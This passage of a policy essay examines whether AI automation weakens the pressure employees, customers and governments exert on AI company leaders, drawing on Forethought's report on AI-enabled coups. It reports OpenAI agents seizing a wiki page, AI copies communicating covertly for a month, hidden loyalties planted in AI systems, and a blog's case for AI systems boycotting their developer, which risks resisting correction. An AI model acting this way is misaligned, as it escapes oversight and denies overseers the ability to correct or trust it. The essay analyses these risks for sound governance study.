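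This dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI backed the Illinois law. Their support suggests that neither company expected those laws to threaten its business, which is unsurprising given how small the fines are. It doesn't prove capture, because a company that already publishes safety plans has a legitimate interest in making its competitors do the same.

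Political abuse is at least as serious a danger. Trump's demand that Tan resign and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic show how officials can use broad powers against a leader they dislike. A president who could dismiss the head of an AI company for endangering the public could also threaten one who refused to help with surveillance, or protect a reckless one who supported him.

The procedure for removing bankers gives them some protection, because officials have to prove specific misconduct and an independent court can review the decision. Banking regulators also have decades of experience and detailed standards for judging what is unsafe. But AI experts still disagree about how likely current models are to cause a disaster, so a law against "unsafe" leadership would give an AI regulator broad discretion.

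Lawmakers could start with misconduct that a court can judge without settling that disagreement. They could let a judge bar from office a leader who knowingly lied to safety officials, or who kept a model on sale after a final order to withdraw it. Such a law would not apply to a leader who took terrible risks openly and legally. But leaders would find it much harder to treat the penalties for ignoring reporting duties and withdrawal orders as a business expense, because they could also lose office.

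## Whether automation will weaken these checks

Engineers can threaten to leave, subscribers can cancel and governments can take their contracts elsewhere because an AI company needs something from each of them. Frontier developers are building systems that could reduce those needs. The argument that this will free their leaders from outside pressure has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Leaders are constrained because they need other people's cooperation.
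2. AI systems can replace much of that cooperation.
3. AI systems may obey orders that people would refuse.
4. Therefore, the constraint on leaders weakens as automation advances.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest version of this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a country. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse to help. They think AI systems better than the top human experts would change this in three ways. Leaders could replace their staff with systems loyal only to them. A few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. Someone could give a system a hidden loyalty, so that it appeared to serve an institution while advancing one person's interests.

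The three researchers consider heads of frontier developers among the people most likely to attempt such a coup, along with heads of state and military officials. But one of their scenarios begins without anyone planning a coup. A developer builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some of the engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions as well as illegal ones, but managers successfully argue that this would hurt productivity. The company then has a workforce that will carry out any lawful order. It would not have objected to Google's military contracts or OpenAI's advertising, since both were lawful.

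Forethought stresses that the danger depends on AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, when it published the report.

### Cooperation also protects leaders

History gives the first premise some support. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson recalls that a military government in Ghana handed power back to a more democratic one because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it ran the country. He adds that leaders who depend on helpers must find justifications those helpers will accept.

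But in the clearest case at a frontier developer, employees threatened to leave in order to protect a leader. If OpenAI could have run without most of its staff in November 2023, its directors could have ignored the letter demanding Sam Altman's return. Automation would therefore weaken employees' power to keep a leader in office as well as their power to constrain one. Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors could more easily use their legal power of removal, because fewer people could threaten to leave with the chief executive. Automation would not have this effect at Meta or SpaceX, where the founder controls the vote.

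Even at Anthropic and OpenAI, the directors would need the AI workforce to follow their instructions during a dispute. If it still obeyed a chief executive they had just dismissed, the directors could lose control of the company.

### How much of the work can AI do?

AI writes most of the new code at some frontier developers. At Google, the share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and has since reached 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. At Anthropic, AI generated more than 80% of the code merged into the company's products by May 2026, and each engineer's output rose eightfold, according to PulseAugur's *Anthropic AI writes 80% of code, DeepMind accelerates science*. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Meta set some teams a target of making 55% of their code changes with help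 from AI agents.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) notes that some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming. Its lead author, Helen Toner, is a former OpenAI board member.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how many people a company could do without. Google's developers, for example, still review what AI produces. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. Their involvement doesn't prove that DeepMind needs all its engineers, because if each person's contribution typically takes only five minutes, a much smaller staff could do the same job.

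DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed a month later. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the process he described, scientists still design, train and debug new models, with AI's help. The two accounts may therefore differ more about speed than about whether DeepMind needs people.

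OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, the company's AI agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that its research staff worked. OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The agents also did very little high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue and when to release a model.

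The same report describes a smaller change that could affect how staff organise. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Fewer people came in 2026, because they could ask an agent instead, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers who seldom ask each other for help may know less about each other's work, which would make it harder to spot a problem or find colleagues who share a worry. Lawyers and recruiters use agents heavily too. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the average lawyer or recruiter there now generates more than 85% of their AI output with Codex, the company's agent.

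Pay is probably better evidence of whom companies need than any of these measures. Companies still offer very large sums to the best researchers, which would make little sense if AI could already do those researchers' jobs. But they may want some of these researchers to help finish automating research, so the demand might not last. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The second premise is therefore partly true already. AI does a large share of the routine work, and a developer could probably lose more of its ordinary engineers than it could have in 2023, but it still needs its senior researchers.

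### Will AI systems obey?

The third premise may overstate how often people refuse. Far more of Google's employees signed the letter against Project Maven than resigned over it. An obedient AI workforce would remove a check that people rarely use, but that check could matter a great deal when a leader gives an extreme order. Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history.

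AI systems won't necessarily do whatever a leader wants. Forethought expects companies to face pressure to make their systems follow the law and ordinary ethical norms. However, leaders have a say in how their company trains its systems, so they can influence what a system does when an instruction conflicts with a norm, but they can't control an employee's conscience in this way.

Current AI systems do not reliably obey anyone. Fortune (2026) reports that, besides the attack on Hugging Face, a different group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki page and that the company failed to disclose it. Disobedience like this does not protect the public from a reckless leader, because the agents were not refusing a bad order. But it gives the company a reason to keep people who can supervise the agents, and to train later systems to follow instructions more strictly. If that training works, it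 will make AI safer in one way, but it will also remove one of the reasons a leader needs staff.

### When a company needs half as many people

Whether the conclusion follows depends on what the remaining employees do. Suppose an AI company has 200 engineers who contribute equally to work worth $1 billion. It wants to sign a contract worth $300 million, but the chief executive is certain that 40% of the engineers will resign if it does. Losing those 80 engineers would cost the company $400 million because it can't replace them quickly, so it drops the contract. AI then halves the number of engineers the company needs.

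| Situation | Engineers who would resign | Loss from each departure | Total loss | Does the company drop the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 80 of 200 | $5m | $400m | Yes |
| The company still employs 200 but needs only 100 | 80 of 200 | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| It has kept 100, and nobody else can do their work | 40 of 100 | $10m | $400m | Yes |
| It has kept 100, but AI or new recruits could make up half of the lost work | 40 of 100 | $5m | $200m | No |
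| The same, but the team's work is now worth $2 billion | 40 of 100 | $10m | $400m | Yes |
| It has kept 100, and AI could make up nine-tenths of the lost work | 40 of 100 | $1m | $40m | No |

Once the company has cut its surplus staff, the pattern is easier to see as a formula. Write V for the value of the team's work, N for the number of engineers and a for the share of lost work that the company could make up. The loss from one departure is

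V(1 − a) / N.

If V and a stay the same, halving N doubles the loss from one engineer leaving. If a instead rises from zero, each remaining engineer still gains leverage as long as the company can make up less than half of the lost work. But the loss if everyone left is V(1 − a), which falls as soon as AI can replace any of the work. Automation can therefore give each remaining engineer more power while weakening the staff as a whole.

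OpenAI expects something like the outcome in the third row, at least for a while. It predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks. It also names computing power as a limit on progress, so chip and cloud suppliers might gain some of the leverage that engineers lose.

Forty people can organise more easily than eighty, but the leader decides which engineers to keep and may prefer the ones who don't object. The company can also afford to pay each remaining engineer more. If bonuses of $5 million each persuaded all 40 objectors to stay, the company would spend $200 million and still come out $100 million ahead by signing the contract.

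The engineers have the least leverage in the second row, when AI can do half the work but the company has not yet cut its staff. They may not know how replaceable they have become, because managers see the internal tests and the budgets. They could then make a threat that would have worked a year earlier and find the chief executive happy to let them go.

Employees' leverage will therefore probably fall unevenly. Ordinary engineers are likely to lose it first, while a small group of senior researchers gains some. Those researchers will lose it too if AI learns to do their work.

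### Customers who matter less

A company needs fewer customers if it can earn more by using its best model itself than by selling access to it. Developers already use some models that the public cannot. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports that one of the company's internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about the equations for fluid motion. Willison noticed that OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher jumped in late July 2026, and guesses that staff got access then to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Mink's *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* suggests that early access and large budgets for running models could help leading developers extend their lead.

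Customers would keep some leverage over a company that didn't sell its newest model, as long as their money helped pay for the computers that run it. They couldn't boycott the new model, but the company would still need income from its older models, or from investors who expected a return, so a boycott of the older models could hurt it. Customers would matter much less if the company could use the internal model to make money in other ways, such as designing drugs and selling the rights to them.

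### Governments that depend on a developer

Governments may need frontier models to protect themselves from other people's AI. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, compares this to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. AI can now find so many flaws in important software that developers have to use AI to find and fix them in time. Cotra thinks the public might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude" if one company pulled far ahead.

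The Pentagon's switch away from Anthropic shows that a government can stop depending on one AI company when others have similar models. Cotra worries that a lead of a few months could become a much larger gap in ability once AI greatly speeds up research. An official who wanted to punish the leading company would then have no good substitute for its model, and an order to withdraw the model might hurt the government more than the company.

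Davidson told AXRP that arms makers have not seized power in the countries they supply partly because they need soldiers to operate their weapons, and partly because armies buy from several companies. AI could remove both obstacles if machines replaced soldiers and one developer's systems designed most of the weapons.

Governments could also come to depend on AI companies for money. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments funded by resources such as oil become less accountable to their citizens. If a few AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its officials might worry less about voters and more about upsetting those companies.

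Automation could strengthen governments in one respect. If officials took over a frontier developer in 2026, they would risk losing the researchers who make it valuable, but they could take over a highly automated company without persuading many people to stay. This would make the company's leader easier to remove, but it could also give a reckless government control of the technology.

### AI systems that refuse or report

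Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around a company's security. It also proposes that a company's AI should not help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. Under that rule, a chief executive facing dismissal could not use the AI workforce to hide evidence from the directors. Forethought also recommends that AI systems alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup.

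A chief executive runs the company that trains the system, and so could order a new version without the rule. Forethought accepts that leaders could remove some of the safeguards, but says this becomes harder when several people have to approve changes and outsiders can see the rules that a company trains its AI to follow. It also thinks that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even safeguards that a determined leader could defeat would stop some of them. The system might also misread an ambiguous law or report something innocent, but people could investigate its reports before acting on them.

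These replies are fairly convincing for fraud or a coup. They are much less convincing when a chief executive takes a reckless but lawful risk. Most of the safety researchers who resigned in 2026 were worried about that kind of risk.

### Wider access and outside auditors

Cotra would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. Customers could then withhold their business, and outsiders would know how capable the best models were. But selling a model that is excellent at finding security flaws could also help criminals.

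Forethought therefore proposes sharing dangerous abilities more selectively. People who protect important systems would get hacking tools first, and trusted people such as employees, directors, auditors and legislators from different parties could use models that are too risky for the public. This would deal with much of the danger, but it would not preserve customers' leverage, because legislators with free access cannot put pressure on a company by cancelling a subscription.

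Auditors could also check a company's claims about its models. Forethought wants them to see a model's internal workings, its training data and preferably the code used to train it. Auditors might still miss a problem because the company has better AI than they do, so the proposal would also give them the company's most powerful research tools.

A company may not agree to that unless the law requires it. OpenAI gave METR access to internal information after the Hugging Face incident, but its leaders could refuse next time. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, the year OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher. Even then, an auditor who finds something alarming will need a board or a regulator willing to act on it.

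### Several suppliers for government

Forethought recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems could not by itself make a coup possible. This would also make a government less dependent on any one company's leader. But having many contractors would not be enough if they all used the same developer's AI to design their products.

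Cotra sees a conflict between this goal and safety, because closely matched companies have less time to make their systems safe. This concern is partly answered by the fact that a government needs only a second supplier good enough to switch to, not one as good as the leader. Officials would still have to accept a somewhat worse product in an emergency.

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used other suppliers to escape the limits that Anthropic had set. Competition made the Pentagon less dependent on one leader, but it also weakened a restriction on the government. Congress could prevent this by writing the most important limits into law, so that they apply whichever supplier officials use.

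### Could AI systems have leverage of their own?

If AI systems do the work that employees used to do, perhaps they could also withhold it in protest. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, a company could easily respond by restoring earlier versions from backups, and the striking systems would then have to persuade those versions to join them. An AI system also has little ability to make sure its goals last.

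A more practical approach would be for an AI system to ask people for help. In the blog's example, an AI system tells a few well-known bloggers that someone at the company lied to it about something important and that the company refused to put things right. It then asks the public to boycott the company until the company disciplines that person. The AI system would depend on other people to put pressure on the company, as did the campaigners who asked shoppers to stop buying StarKist tuna.

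The blog first argued that separate copies of an AI system would find it hard to communicate with each other, but later added a correction because a significant number of OpenAI's systems had been communicating for a month without anyone noticing. Organising may therefore be easier for them than it seemed, although agreeing on a demand takes much more than exchanging messages.

The main danger is that an AI system could use this leverage to stop its developer from correcting its goals. Bayesian Investor recognises this risk but thinks such a boycott could also push a reckless chief executive towards caution. People would still decide whether to join and could ignore a demand that seemed self-serving, but that protection would be weak against a very persuasive AI system.

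If a company's AI systems boycotted it successfully, the company would probably train its next models to be more subservient. That would please people who want AI systems to accept correction, but it would make those systems less likely to refuse a leader's bad order. AI systems therefore look like a poor substitute for employees with leverage, whom a leader cannot retrain after losing a dispute.

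### Securing rights before staff become replaceable

Forethought says that employees should keep their influence over AI development even after companies could replace them. To do so, they will have to win lasting rights while their employers still need them, which is also why organisers at DeepMind want a union soon.

This plan assumes that leaders will agree to something permanent. A leader who expects to need far fewer engineers in two years has a reason to offer them money instead. A single bonus would settle the dispute, while a right to outside inspections could delay every later model. To win that right, employees would have to turn down the money, and many of them own shares that could lose value if development slowed.

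Rights that employees win while they have leverage may not last once they lose it. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons did not last, because it was only company policy. A contract would last longer if someone could still afford to enforce it. The strongest protection would be a law that gave employees or outsiders the right to go to court.

Some employees' rights would disappear with their jobs. An engineer's right to refuse military work is useless once the company replaces her with AI. Employees who want a lasting check might do better to use their leverage to demand that a minimum number of people with access to the evidence approve each major release, and that those people can warn an outside regulator without losing their jobs. These protections would also cover anyone who held those posts later.

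Employees would also need to act before AI could do most of their work. The engineers in the worked example could cost the company $400 million before automation, but only $40 million once AI could do nine-tenths of their work. Their employer would probably know before they did that AI had reached that point.
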